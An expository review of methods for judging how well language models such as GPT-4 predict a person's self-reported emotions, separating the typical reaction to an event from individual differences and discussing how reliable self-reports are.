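# How accurately language models predict an individual's emotional reactions, judged by self-report

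## What the models are asked to predict

Emotion prediction from text is the task of inferring, from a written account of an event, what the person in it felt. Researchers first gave this task to human judges and small purpose-built classifiers, and more recently to large language models such as GPT-4, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to written instructions. The experiencer is the person the event happened to, and a self-report is that person's own statement or rating of what they felt. An observer is anyone else, human or model, who judges what the experiencer felt.

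Some models' predictions come close to the self-reports of the people who experienced the events, but it is less clear why. A model may be inferring how a particular person saw the event and felt about it, or it may be predicting how people usually react to events of that kind.

### One trial from start to finish

For *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) collected 6,600 short event descriptions from paid online workers. They gave each writer an emotion word and asked for a real event that had caused that emotion. One writer, given the word "pride", answered, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Each writer then rated 21 statements about their event from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), including that it was sudden, that it was pleasant, that their own behaviour had caused it, and that they could influence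 what was going on.

The researchers took 1,200 of the descriptions, used dots to hide any word that revealed the emotion, and showed each text to five other people. These readers had to imagine themselves in the writer's place, pick one of twelve emotions or "no emotion", and fill in the same 21 ratings as they thought the writer would have. All five readers of the funeral description picked sadness.

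A model can take the place of such a reader. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) gave GPT-4 the same 1,200 texts. Their prompt told the model to act as an expert in human psychology and rate each of the 21 statements with a whole number from 1 to 5. A second version also asked for one emotion from the list. The researchers then compared the model's ratings with the writer's own. The model had only the text, without the writer's voice, face or history, and texts in this collection average about twenty words.

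The emotion label here is a slightly odd self-report. The writer did not look at an event and name the feeling, but looked for an event to fit a name that the researchers had supplied. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, went the other way round. Each of their 1,000 participants described a recent event that had mattered emotionally, with a chatbot asking guiding questions and stitching the answers together, and only afterwards rated and named what they had felt. (Self-reports have errors of their own, whichever way a researcher collects them.)

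### Emotion words, valence and arousal

Researchers ask for a feeling in several formats, and the choice affects what counts as a mistake.

The most familiar format is the emotion word. Many lists start from the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman treated as basic (joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise) and add others such as guilt, shame, pride or relief. The words are easy to understand, but the answers are awkward to score. One writer in the collection by Troiano and colleagues felt joy at finally mastering a song on the guitar, and all five readers answered pride. If only one answer is accepted, pride is scored as just as wrong as disgust. Sun and colleagues therefore let people choose several words, including both pleasant and unpleasant ones, and rate the strength of their positive and negative emotions separately on seven-point scales.

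In another format, the model rates the feeling on two continuous scales instead of naming it. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, but anger is more activated. Troiano and colleagues point out that a system using these scales doesn't have to choose one word when several would fit, and that it can represent what sadness and anger have in common. However, the scales lose some detail. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so a person who wants to shout at somebody and a person who wants to run away can have nearly the same ratings.

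### Appraisal: why one event yields different feelings

Most work in this area adopts the view that anger and fear differ in how the person evaluates the event. Psychologists call this evaluation an appraisal. It covers how much the event matters to the person, who or what caused it, whether anyone can control it, and what will follow from it. Appraisal theories all claim that emotions arise from these evaluations rather than from the event itself.

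*Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the claim with a breakup. Someone who holds themselves responsible for it is likely to feel guilt or regret, while someone who holds the other person responsible is likely to feel anger. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) uses the example of losing a job. The person may feel regret if they attribute the loss to their own avoidable mistakes, anger if they think it was unfair and deliberate, or relief if the workplace was toxic.

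In a 1985 study, the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth described fifteen emotions by their positions on six appraisal dimensions. Guilt and anger are close on unpleasantness (0.60 and 0.85, where a higher number means more of the quality) but far apart on the person's own responsibility (1.31 and −0.94). The difference between guilt and anger in the breakup example therefore comes mostly from this one dimension.

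Klaus Scherer, another leading appraisal theorist, arranged the evaluations as a sequence of checks, which runs roughly as follows for the breakup. The person first considers whether the event affects them at all. They then assess who caused it, what it means for their plans and how soon they must respond. Next they judge whether they can influence what happens or live with what they cannot change. Last, they compare the event with their own standards and those of the people around them. Two people can reach different answers at any check, because the answers depend on their goals, beliefs and circumstances.

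The funeral fits the same pattern. In *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?*, Klinger (2023) attributes the difference between the proud writer and the sad readers to control, associating sadness with events a person could not control and pride with events they could. The readers were presumably thinking of the death, and the writer of organising the funeral. Klinger also distinguishes personality traits, which are facts about a person, from emotions, which depend on the person's interaction with a situation. If that is right, neither knowledge of funerals nor knowledge of the writer's personality is enough on its own to predict what this writer felt.

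Psychologists disagree about what appraisal theory describes. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) presents two readings, that the theory describes the process that produces a person's emotions and that it describes the folk psychology onlookers use to make sense of other people's emotions. These may both be true, but the dispute limits what one can conclude when a model pairs appraisals with emotions as the theory predicts, such as blame on others with anger and blame on oneself with guilt. The model could have learned that pattern from the explanations people write of one another, without getting any particular person's appraisals right.

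### Whose judgement counts as the right answer

"Accuracy" needs a standard, and published studies use at least three: the experiencer's self-report, one observer's judgement, and the average of many people.

Self-reports are the obvious choice but the hardest to get, because researchers need access to the person at the time of the study. Most existing text about emotional events comes from people no researcher questioned. Zhan and colleagues worked with 241 posts from an online support forum about COVID-19. They had two trained linguistics students judge how the posters saw their situations, on 24 dimensions and with written reasons. A single post took about half an hour, so both students rated only 40 posts, and just one student rated each of the other 201. These ratings were made carefully, but they are observers' judgments rather than self-reports. In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification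 in Text*, Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020) also had annotators add appraisals to event descriptions that other people had written, and acknowledged that the annotators had no access to the private state of the people who experienced the events.

An average of many people's ratings smooths out the quirks of any one observer. In some studies it is also the only possible standard, because the people described are fictional and can't report how they felt. Tak and Gratch, for example, gave GPT-4 200 short stories that two neuroscientists had written to evoke twenty different emotions. In one, a student fails a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the reading, and he then refuses to raise her grade. The study compared the model's mean rating of the story with the mean rating of the people who read it.

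From here on, "typical reaction" means the average of what people in a stated population report feeling when a given event happens to them. The average of what observers think the experiencer felt is a different measure. It may be a decent substitute, but that needs to be shown, because people can share a mistaken idea of how an event feels.

In the funeral example, a model that answers "sadness" agrees with all five readers but disagrees with the person who was there. Whose answer the model should match depends on its use. Tak and Gratch suggest that a storytelling system should follow how people in general perceive a scene, while a system for personal therapy has to follow what the individual actually feels.

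### Who reacts to what

Studies also differ in how they pair people with events.

A researcher can show the same film clip or story to a hundred people and ask each of them what they feel. Because everyone has faced the same event, the researcher can calculate the typical reaction and how far each person departs from it. This is the cleanest way to test whether a model can tell apart two people in the same situation, but it requires people to report their own feelings. The three collections that Zhou and colleagues used have two, five or eight ratings per event, and these come from readers judging how somebody else saw the event. Such ratings differ because observers interpret the event differently, and those differences may not match the differences among people who actually go through an event such as a breakup.

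Alternatively, each person describes an event from their own life, as in the collections of Troiano and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, and the model must infer what they felt from that account. The wording may reflect how the writer saw the event. But each event has only one experiencer, so the typical reaction to it can't be measured directly. Sun and colleagues had five observers rate 500 of their 1,000 accounts, but those ratings are guesses at what the writer felt. Much of the variation in the writers' own ratings also comes from differences between the events, such as a birthday and a burglary, rather than between the people.

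In the remaining design, the same person reports repeatedly over days or weeks, for instance whenever a phone prompts them, and researchers compare that person's reports across time. A model might correctly predict that someone is generally cheerful but not which afternoons were bad. Researchers couldn't detect this with only one report per person.

### Four measures of agreement

A handful of statistics will come up again and again.

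- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line.
- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement found among raters to the disagreement that chance alone would produce, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and reported ratings, so that lower is better and large misses count heavily.
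- F1, for emotion words, is the number of correct words divided by that number plus half of all errors, where both a wrong word given and a right word missed count as errors.

Correlation and RMSE can give very different assessments of the same predictions. Suppose a person rates three events 1, 2 and 3 for pleasantness and a model predicts 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 because the order and spacing are right, but the RMSE is 2 because every prediction is two points too high.

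### What a high score leaves open

A model's predictions can agree closely with self-reports even if they reflect only how people usually react to an event, rather than this person's feelings and appraisals. In an invented example, four people rate how pleasant an event was from 0 to 10. Two won a promotion and report 9 and 7, and two failed an exam and report 3 and 1. A model that predicts 8 for any promotion and 2 for any failed exam uses no information about the individuals beyond the event. Its predictions still correlate with their self-reports at 0.95, because the ratings for the two events are so far apart, but they don't show which of the two promoted people was happier.

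Real texts raise the same difficulty. One description in the collection by Troiano and colleagues is about going into hospital, and all five readers correctly answered fear. The writer didn't say whether they were facing an operation, had been in an accident or were visiting somebody, and the readers' 21 appraisal ratings were far from the writer's, with an RMSE of 2.08 on the five-point scale. The readers named the emotion correctly without knowing the writer's situation, presumably because hospitals frighten people.

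Wrong predictions can be as hard to interpret as correct ones. Another writer contributed the words "Breaking up with my partner" and reported no particular emotion, while all five readers chose sadness. Readers couldn't tell from the text who ended the relationship, whom the writer blamed, or that the writer felt little. Even an observer with perfect insight into human feeling would probably have guessed the usual reaction and been wrong. To learn whether a model does more than predict the typical reaction, one has to compare its answers with both that reaction and the self-report, and measure its accuracy separately for cases where the two match and cases where they differ.

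## Separating the typical reaction from the individual one

A person's rating of a feeling reflects how most people react to the event, what this person is generally like, and how this person reacted to this particular event. An observer can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Psychologists separated these influences long before language models existed, by writing each rating as a sum of components.

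### The parts of a rating

Suppose several people rate how they feel in each of the same situations. Every rating can then be written as

*rating = overall mean + situation effect + person effect + person-by-situation effect + error*

Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, illustrates the sum with three made-up people who rate their anxiety in three situations.

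| | Speech | First date | Funeral | Person's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Situation's mean | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

The overall mean is 5.9. The situation effect is a situation's average minus the overall mean. For funerals it is +1.4, so the typical reaction to a funeral in this tiny population is 5.9 + 1.4 = 7.3.

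The person effect is the difference between one person's average and the overall mean. Person 1's effect is +0.8, so this person is a somewhat anxious type. In *Evidence for the Existence of Emotion Dispositions*, Scherer (2021) describes this sort of tendency, in which some people consistently feel certain emotions more often or more strongly than most others do in similar situations.

The person-by-situation effect is what remains after accounting for the other effects. Given the funeral and Person 1's general anxiety, the expected rating is 8.1. Person 1 reported 9, which leaves +0.9. The expected rating for Person 2 is 7.1, but Person 2 reported 5, which leaves −2.1. Differences in how people appraise situations could produce this remainder. For example, two people could be equally angry on average, but one may get angry as soon as something blocks their plans, and the other only after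 deciding that somebody did it unfairly and on purpose.

Error is the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the same feeling again, for example because they made a slip or read the scale differently. With only one rating per person and situation, researchers cannot separate error from the person-by-situation effect. Person 2 may really be calm at funerals or may have answered carelessly. To find out, researchers need repeated ratings or several questions about the same feeling.

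An observer who knows only the typical reaction would predict 7.3 for all three people at the funeral. That prediction matches their average, but it is 1.7 too low for Person 1 and 2.3 too high for Person 2.

### How well a predictor can score without knowing anyone

The following example is invented, with round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It uses variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Let the ratings have a total variance of 1, and let the parts be unrelated to one another, so that their variances add up:

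- situation effects: 0.50
- person effects: 0.15
- person-by-situation effects: 0.20
- error: 0.15

A hypothetical "typical predictor" would give only the exact typical reaction to each situation. Its predictions would match the typical part of each rating and be uncorrelated with the rest, so their correlation with the ratings would be the square root of the typical part's share of the variance.

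In the first comparison, a separate group of 100 people rates each situation, and the researcher correlates the predictions with the group means. The components that differ between raters have a total variance of 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50, and averaging over 100 people cuts this to 0.005. The group means therefore have a variance of 0.505, of which 0.50 comes from the situations. The correlation is √(0.50/0.505), or about 0.995.

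Next, the researcher pools all the individual ratings without averaging them. The situations now account for 0.50 of a total variance of 1, so the correlation drops to √0.50, or 0.71.

Finally, the researcher correlates the predictions with one person's ratings of many situations. The person effect is the same in every rating, so it can't affect the correlation, and the remaining variance is 0.85. The correlation is √(0.50/0.85), or 0.77.

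So the same predictions score 0.995, 0.71 or 0.77, depending on what the researcher compares them with. None of these scores reflects knowledge of an individual, because the typical predictor gives the same number to everyone in the same situation.

A predictor also given every person effect and person-by-situation effect would capture 0.85 of the variance and reach a correlation of √0.85, or 0.92. The correlation can't reach 1 because nothing about the person predicts the error. The table adds a predictor that accounts for how each person generally feels but not for how they respond to particular situations.

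| What the predictor knows | All ratings pooled | Within one person | After subtracting the typical reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation effects only | 0.71 | 0.77 | no distinctive accuracy |
| Situation and person effects | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Situation, person and person-by-situation effects | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Knowing everything about the individuals raises the pooled correlation only from 0.71 to 0.92. Knowing only how each person generally feels raises it to 0.81 but leaves the within-person correlation at 0.77.

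The typical predictor's pooled correlation also depends on the choice of situations. If the researcher adds weddings and car crashes until the variance of the situation effects doubles to 1.0, the total variance becomes 1.5 and the correlation rises to 0.82, even though the predictor uses no new information about any individual.

### How much people differ in real data

The shares in real data can differ greatly from the invented ones. Lakey reviews studies that estimated the real shares, and three sets of results concern feelings or something close to an appraisal.

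| What people rated | Situation | Person | Person-by-situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own anxiety in described situations (22 samples) | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Own anxiety with each other member of a group | 3% | 15% | 37% |
| How supportive other people are | 7% | 27% | 62% |

The first row comes from the psychologists Endler and Hunt, whose questionnaire asked people how anxious they would be in situations such as setting off on a long car trip, giving a speech or receiving a police summons. The person-by-situation share was more than twice the situation share. In such data, a perfect predictor of the typical reaction would correlate only about 0.26 with individual ratings, the square root of the situation share of 0.07. However, people were imagining these situations, and the situation share was kept low by a range that was probably much narrower than in a collection of real-life events. About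 two thirds of the variance lay outside the three effects, and some of that must be error.

In the second row, the "situations" are other people. Graduate students in a therapy training group and patients in group therapy rated how anxious each other member made them. Very little of this anxiety came from some members making everyone anxious. Most of what the researchers could explain was specific to the pair, so to predict it, an observer would have needed to know how the rater felt about that particular member. The third row, which combines many studies, shows a similar pattern for judgements of support.

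These figures show that individual differences in emotion can be much larger than the differences between situations. Each share depends on the situations and people sampled, so none is a general estimate of how much emotions depend on the individual.

### Cronbach's four components

Psychologists first ran into this problem with human judges. In the early 1950s, researchers often measured "empathy" by asking one person to fill in a questionnaire as they thought another person had, and then checking how closely the answers agreed. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded his better-known article of 1955, showed that such a score mixes together four different things. He squared the gap between each prediction and each real answer and split the average into these components:

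- Elevation: whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall.
- Differential elevation: whether the judge knows which people give higher answers across all the questions.
- Stereotype accuracy: whether the judge knows which questions get higher answers from people in general.
- Differential accuracy: whether the judge knows how a particular person departs from the average on a particular question, after allowing for that person's overall level.

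If situations replace the questions, the components match the overall mean, the person effect, the situation effect and the person-by-situation effect. ("Stereotype" here means the norm for the group.) The components match because Endler and Hunt applied Cronbach's methods to anxiety while they were in the same psychology department as him, at the University of Illinois.

Cronbach cites an experiment by Lorge and Diamond that shows how a judge can improve without understanding anyone better. Judges estimated what proportion of people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 with the real proportions, and the poorest judges' correlated 0.56. The poorest judges also reached 0.73 after the experimenters told them how hard a few of the items were, which gave them information only about the population.

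Cronbach also analysed a small data set from Cornell University. Eight applicants for jobs as interviewers interviewed one another, rated their own reactions (for instance, how much at ease they had felt) and predicted their partners' ratings. They predicted well which questions would get higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.74. Their correlations for telling people apart were mostly positive but low. Cronbach warned that eight people and eight questions were too few to generalise from.

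To minimize squared error, a judge should make the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions equal to the true spread multiplied by the correlation between predictions and truth. Cronbach uses the example of a teacher guessing pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16. If the guesses correlate 0.4 with the real scores, the best spread is 0.4 × 16, or 6.4, and the average squared error is 84% of what the teacher would get by guessing the class average for everybody. If the teacher instead spreads the guesses as widely as the real scores, the error rises to 120%, so guessing the average would be more accurate even though the teacher knows something about the pupils.

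With emotions too, an observer with some real insight into individuals could have a larger RMSE than one who predicts the typical reaction every time. Cronbach cites evidence from his colleague Gage, whose judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual. Zhou and colleagues found that language models estimated average appraisal ratings better than the variation around them, but a model that varies its predictions too little may still be making the smallest errors it can on individuals. RMSE alone therefore can't show who understands people best, and it helps to report the correlation and the spread separately.

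The psychologist David Kenny writes that Cronbach's work "killed accuracy research for a generation", as researchers concluded that accuracy was too complicated to measure, was impossible to measure, or did not exist.

### Normative and distinctive accuracy

When researchers returned to the subject, they needed a way to measure the components together. The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz introduced the Social Accuracy Model, which combines Cronbach's components with Kenny's methods for studying groups in which people judge one another. He designed it for judgements of personality.

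*Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022) explains its two main quantities with the example of Paige, who has just met Tyler. Paige may be right that Tyler is more outgoing than careless, but most people describe themselves that way, so she could have guessed it without meeting him. This kind of agreement is called normative accuracy. If she notices that, compared with most people, Tyler is more shy than reliable, and he agrees, that is distinctive accuracy.

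To separate the two, a researcher averages everyone's self-reports on each item to get a typical profile, and subtracts it from each person's self-report to get that person's departures from it. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, describes this procedure. For emotions, the items could be ratings of different situations, and the model would be

*prediction = constant + N × (typical rating − average of the typical ratings) + D × (self-report − typical rating) + error*

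N measures normative accuracy and D measures distinctive accuracy. An observer who always predicts the typical reaction has an N of 1 and a D of 0. In Lakey's example, Person 2's funeral rating was 5, which is 2.3 below the typical rating of 7.3. An observer with an N of 1 and a D of 0.5 would predict half of that difference, giving a rating of about 6.2.

N and D can vary with both the observer and the person judged, so researchers can ask whether some observers are better than others and whether some people are easier to judge. If the only observer were a single language model, they could still find out whose feelings it predicts well.

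Tissera and colleagues note that people generally show less distinctive accuracy than normative accuracy, and that distinctive accuracy is harder to achieve by chance. They add that normative accuracy is ambiguous. If Paige correctly judges Tyler to be like most people, she may be applying her general knowledge to everyone she meets, or she may have paid attention to Tyler and seen that he really is ordinary. A correct prediction of sadness at a funeral is ambiguous in the same way, because the observer may have relied on the norm or on good evidence in the account that this mourner felt what most mourners feel. Low distinctive accuracy across many people is much better evidence that an observer is relying on the norm than any one typical answer is.

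The two kinds of accuracy can also move in opposite directions. According to *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, one of Kenny's models predicts that people who try to be accurate will gain distinctive accuracy and lose normative accuracy. If the gain and loss were about equal, overall agreement would stay the same, and a researcher who measured only overall agreement would conclude that trying had no effect.

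### Three tests for a language model

When many people have rated the same events, a researcher can check for distinctive accuracy without fitting the full model.

To remove the typical reaction to each event, a researcher can average the ratings of everyone except the person being predicted and subtract that average from both the model's prediction and the person's self-report. The researcher then correlates the two differences. A positive correlation suggests that the model can predict in which direction, and how far, people depart from the typical reaction.

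Subtracting the other raters' average can create a false correlation when few people have rated each event. If the other raters happen to be unusually cheerful about an event, subtracting their average makes both the prediction and the self-report look too gloomy, so the two seem to agree. In the invented example, the typical predictor should score zero on this test, but it scores about 0.10 with 99 other raters and about 0.41 with only five. With *n* other raters, the false correlation is 1/√(*n* + 1). The researcher can avoid this by splitting the other raters into two groups and subtracting one group's average from the prediction and the other's from the self-report.

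**A model can be compared with the average of other people's ratings.** That average predicts what a person will report without using any information about them. Researchers call it a leave-one-out baseline. If a model doesn't beat the baseline, its overall accuracy is no evidence that it predicts anything specific to individuals. A model that does beat it may still be predicting only the typical reaction, because an average of a few people estimates that reaction poorly. In the invented example, the baseline correlates 0.70 with individual ratings when it uses 99 other people and 0.65 when it uses five. The typical predictor beats both, with a correlation of 0.71.

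A model that is slightly wrong about the typical reaction may also fail to beat the baseline, even if its predictions capture some of how individuals differ. A fairer test is whether the model and the baseline together predict the self-report better than the baseline alone. This test also needs a large group of raters, because the average from a small group is noisy and the model may help only by correcting it.

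Some studies give the model information about the person, such as personality scores or earlier diary entries. Researchers can replace this information with somebody else's and see whether accuracy falls. In the invented example, a predictor with perfect information about individuals would drop from 0.92 to 0.54 if it always received the wrong person's details. The typical predictor would stay at 0.71 because it doesn't use them.

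If accuracy falls when people's details are swapped, the information affected the predictions, but the wrong details could have misled a model that gained nothing from the right ones. The researcher also needs to check that the model predicts better with the correct details than with no personal information. It also matters who is swapped with whom. If accuracy falls when a 20-year-old's details replace a 70-year-old's but not when two 70-year-olds' details are swapped, the model has probably learned the typical reaction of an age group. That is more specific than the typical reaction of everybody, but it doesn't distinguish one 70-year-old from another.

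### When everyone describes a different event

All of this assumes that several people have faced the same situation. When each person describes a different event, we observe only the sum of the situation effect, the person effect and the person-by-situation effect. If someone reports feeling terrible after losing a job, we can't tell from the report whether this was an especially bad way to lose a job, whether the person takes most things hard, or whether this job mattered more to them than it would have to others. The events people describe also depend partly on what they are like. A cautious person, for example, probably has fewer motorcycle accidents to describe.

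The text also contains information about the individual, which makes the two reactions harder to separate. "I lost my job" and "I finally got out of that place" could describe the same dismissal, but most people would probably expect distress from the first sentence and relief from the second. Relief can be classed as this person's individual reaction to losing a job or as the typical reaction to leaving a hated job, depending on how the event is described. The more detailed the description, the more of what was individual becomes part of the situation.

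The typical reaction to an event depends on how the event is described, so a researcher has to specify which description is being used. One option is to write a bare version of each event, such as "losing a job", and collect ratings from many people to whom it has happened. The model then makes one prediction from the bare version and another from the person's full account. Any improvement in predicting how the person departs from the typical reaction must come from what the person wrote. That improvement might not require much inference, though, since the writer may have stated the emotion directly, as in "I was so relieved". If each person describes several events, the researcher can also estimate the person effect and check whether the model has picked up anything beyond a generally cheerful or gloomy tone.

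Studies that follow people through daily life have the same problem, because the changes they record within a person combine the situation effect, the person-by-situation effect and error. In *Moment-to-Moment Interplay Among Stress Appraisals and Emotion Regulation Flexibility in Daily Life*, differences between people accounted for only 20% of the variance in how intense they found their stress and 30% of the variance in how much control they felt they had. The rest was variation within people. Knowing a person's average would therefore leave most of the variation in these appraisals unexplained, but the figures don't show how much of it an observer could predict from the typical reaction to the situation.

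How much of the variation in a feeling comes from differences between people depends on the feeling and the people studied. Among the older adults in *The variability of emotions, physical complaints, intention, and self-efficacy*, these differences accounted for 50% of the variance in cheerfulness, 40% in relaxation, and between 29% and 43% in each of insecurity, anxiousness, irritation and feeling down.

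*Do you feel your body right now?* shows most clearly what such a design can't detect. Participants repeatedly rated how pleasant their bodily sensations were. An effect of time shared by everyone accounted for 0% of the variance, stable differences between people for 33%, and changes over time that differed from person to person for 29%. Situations could still have had typical effects on how people felt, but these wouldn't have appeared as a shared effect of time, because one participant might have been eating lunch and another running for a bus when the same prompt arrived. Typical reactions to those situations would have been included in the 29%, along with anything individual, and separating them would require a record of what each person was doing.

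## How far a self-report can serve as the standard

When a model's prediction differs from a self-report, the error may lie in the self-report. Researchers can't check a reported feeling the way they can check a reported height with a tape measure. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, explains that people's judgements of their own lives have no gold standard to be checked against, because outsiders can't see the thoughts and feelings behind them. Researchers therefore ask the person, and Tak and Gratch note that most computational models of emotion also rely on self-report as their standard.

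Lucas adds that self-reports are not "unimpeachable". People may misremember a feeling, fail to turn it into a point on a scale, or not want to answer honestly. Some of these faults make a good model look inaccurate, while others can make a model that predicts only the typical reaction look more accurate than it is.

### Noise in a single rating

If someone rates their happiness twice within a few seconds, the feeling has hardly had time to change, so any difference between the ratings is mostly error. The survey platform m-Path summarises its team's test of this in *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?* The team prompted 91 people ten times a day for a week to rate twelve emotions from 0 to 100, and repeated one randomly chosen emotion each time. The two ratings of that emotion differed by about 8 points, and the team estimated that error made up 27% of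 the variance within a person.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that isn't random error, so it was about 0.73 here. Single questions about life as a whole are no more reliable. Lucas describes a study in which people rated their satisfaction with life at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. In studies that followed people for years, the estimated reliability of such questions was about 0.67 to 0.75.

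Random error lowers correlations, an effect that psychologists call attenuation:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictions × reliability of the self-reports)*

If self-reports have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect predictor with no random errors of its own would show a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with them. With the m-Path team's reliability figure of 0.73, a perfect predictor of one person's ups and downs could reach at most about 0.85.

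Unreliable self-reports lower a model's correlation with them, so a researcher needs an estimate of their reliability to judge how much of what people feel the model misses. If the observed correlation is 0.62 and the self-reports have a reliability of 0.6, the true correlation is 0.62/√0.6, or about 0.80. If their reliability is 0.9, it is only about 0.65. An estimate of reliability that is too low will make the model look more accurate than it is.

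Noise in self-reports can't explain every poor result. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained an audio model on observers' ratings of recorded speech and tested it on a collection of monologues. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which resembles Pearson's but also penalises differences in average and spread. For arousal, the model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. If the speakers had felt what the observers heard, and noise alone had caused the drop, the reliability of the speakers' ratings would have to be below 0.01. This calculation is rough, because the formula is for Pearson's correlation and because the observers rated short segments while the speakers rated whole monologues of about two minutes. The speakers probably felt something different from what the observers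 heard.

Noise lowers distinctive accuracy more than normative accuracy. In a hypothetical set of ratings, situations account for 0.4 of the variance, real differences in how individuals react for 0.2, and error for 0.4. The reliability is 0.6, so a perfect predictor again correlates 0.77 with the ratings. Subtracting the typical reaction from the ratings removes the 0.4 due to situations but none of the error. Real individual differences make up only 0.2 of the remaining 0.6, so even a perfect predictor correlates just 0.58 with what is left. A model with a distinctive correlation of 0.3 has therefore reached about half the maximum possible.

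An average of several people is easier to match than one person, and how much easier depends on the number of people. If two people's ratings of the same events correlate 0.4, a predictor with perfect knowledge of the typical reaction correlates √0.4, or 0.63, with one person's ratings. For the average of *k* people, the reliability is

*k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

where *r* is the correlation between two people. With eight people this gives 0.84, and the same predictor's correlation rises to 0.92. Tak and Gratch's 200 stories had 1,521 human responses, or fewer than eight per story, and GPT-4's average ratings of pleasantness correlated 0.945 with the human averages. The correlation with any one reader would almost certainly have been lower.

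### Feelings reported from memory

Most written accounts describe experiences that are already over. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* describes Robinson and Clore's theory that people can draw on four kinds of knowledge when they report an emotion: the feeling itself, if they still have it; memories of the moment; beliefs about how such situations feel; and beliefs about themselves. Lucas explains that as an experience recedes, people rely less on memories of the moment and more on ideas about how such situations typically feel.

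Random noise in self-reports lowers their agreement with a language model's predictions, but errors that shift reports towards the typical reaction can raise it. For example, someone who barely remembers a funeral may report sadness because funerals are sad. A model that predicts only the typical reaction will agree with that report better than it would have agreed with what the person felt.

No simple correction is available, because errors in recalled feelings go in both directions. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* covers studies that compare people's recollections of a period with the average of their reports during it. The recalled feelings are usually stronger, but some studies find this only for pleasant feelings, some only for unpleasant ones, and some not at all. In *Misremembering Solitude*, participants remembered more calm, pleasant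 feelings from their time alone than they had reported at the time (an estimated difference of 0.53) and less irritation. They also overestimated how lonely they had been, which would fit a common belief about being alone, although the comparison doesn't show that the belief caused the error.

How accurately people remember a feeling also depends on the kind of feeling. A few days after the US presidential elections of 2008 and 2012, the participants in *Forgetting Feelings* reported how they felt, and a month after the vote they tried to recall it. They recalled the intensity of their emotion about the result more accurately than the intensity of their general mood. Even a short delay can affect how people judge an earlier feeling. In the experiments in *Immediacy bias in emotion perception*, participants perceived their current emotions as more intense than earlier ones even when the pictures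 that had caused them were only two seconds apart.

The timing of a self-report may affect how closely it agrees with observers' ratings. In El-Tawil and colleagues' monologue collection, speakers rated themselves straight after speaking, and their ratings had a concordance with observers' of 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal. In a second collection, people rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and the concordance was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. The researchers think timing probably explains the difference. Watching a recording puts people in roughly the position of an observer, which could make them agree with observers without making them more accurate about what they had felt. But the second collection consisted of acted conversations in segments of about four seconds, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

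### The same scale, used differently

Suppose Ana and Ben feel exactly the same about three events, with a true pleasantness of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. Ana reports 2, 5 and 8. Ben avoids the ends of any scale and reports 4, 5 and 6. An observer predicts 2, 5 and 8 for both of them. These predictions have a correlation of 1 with each person's reports, but the correlation falls to 0.89 when a researcher pools the six ratings. The RMSE for Ben is 1.6.

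Separating the typical reaction doesn't help here. The average ratings are 3, 5 and 7, so Ben seems to mind the bad event less than is typical and to enjoy the good one less. These departures look like individual reactions, although the two people felt the same. A model that had seen Ben's earlier ratings could learn to predict his 4 and his 6, and would get credit for distinctive accuracy when all it had learned was how Ben fills in forms. (The example assumes a common true scale, which is a much bigger assumption when the aim is to compare people's welfare.)

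People can also misunderstand a scale. *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild* cites a study by Healey and colleagues in which participants placed their feelings on a map of valence and arousal. Some thought the centre meant no arousal, when it meant a medium amount, and the ratings didn't correlate with participants' comments.

One remedy is to give people a reference point. *For better or for worse?* (2024) reports an experiment with 178 people in daily life. One method was to show people their previous rating while they made the next one, and the paper reports that this improved measurement. It could help Ben use the scale the same way from one day to the next, but it can't make his 6 mean the same as Ana's 8.

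### Choosing from a list of words

People seem to report how pleasant they feel fairly consistently, whether they use their own words or a rating scale. In *Using Freely Generated Labels Instead of Rating Scales to Assess Emotion*, participants named their current emotion in their own words, and the positivity of those words correlated with the valence ratings they gave at the same moments.

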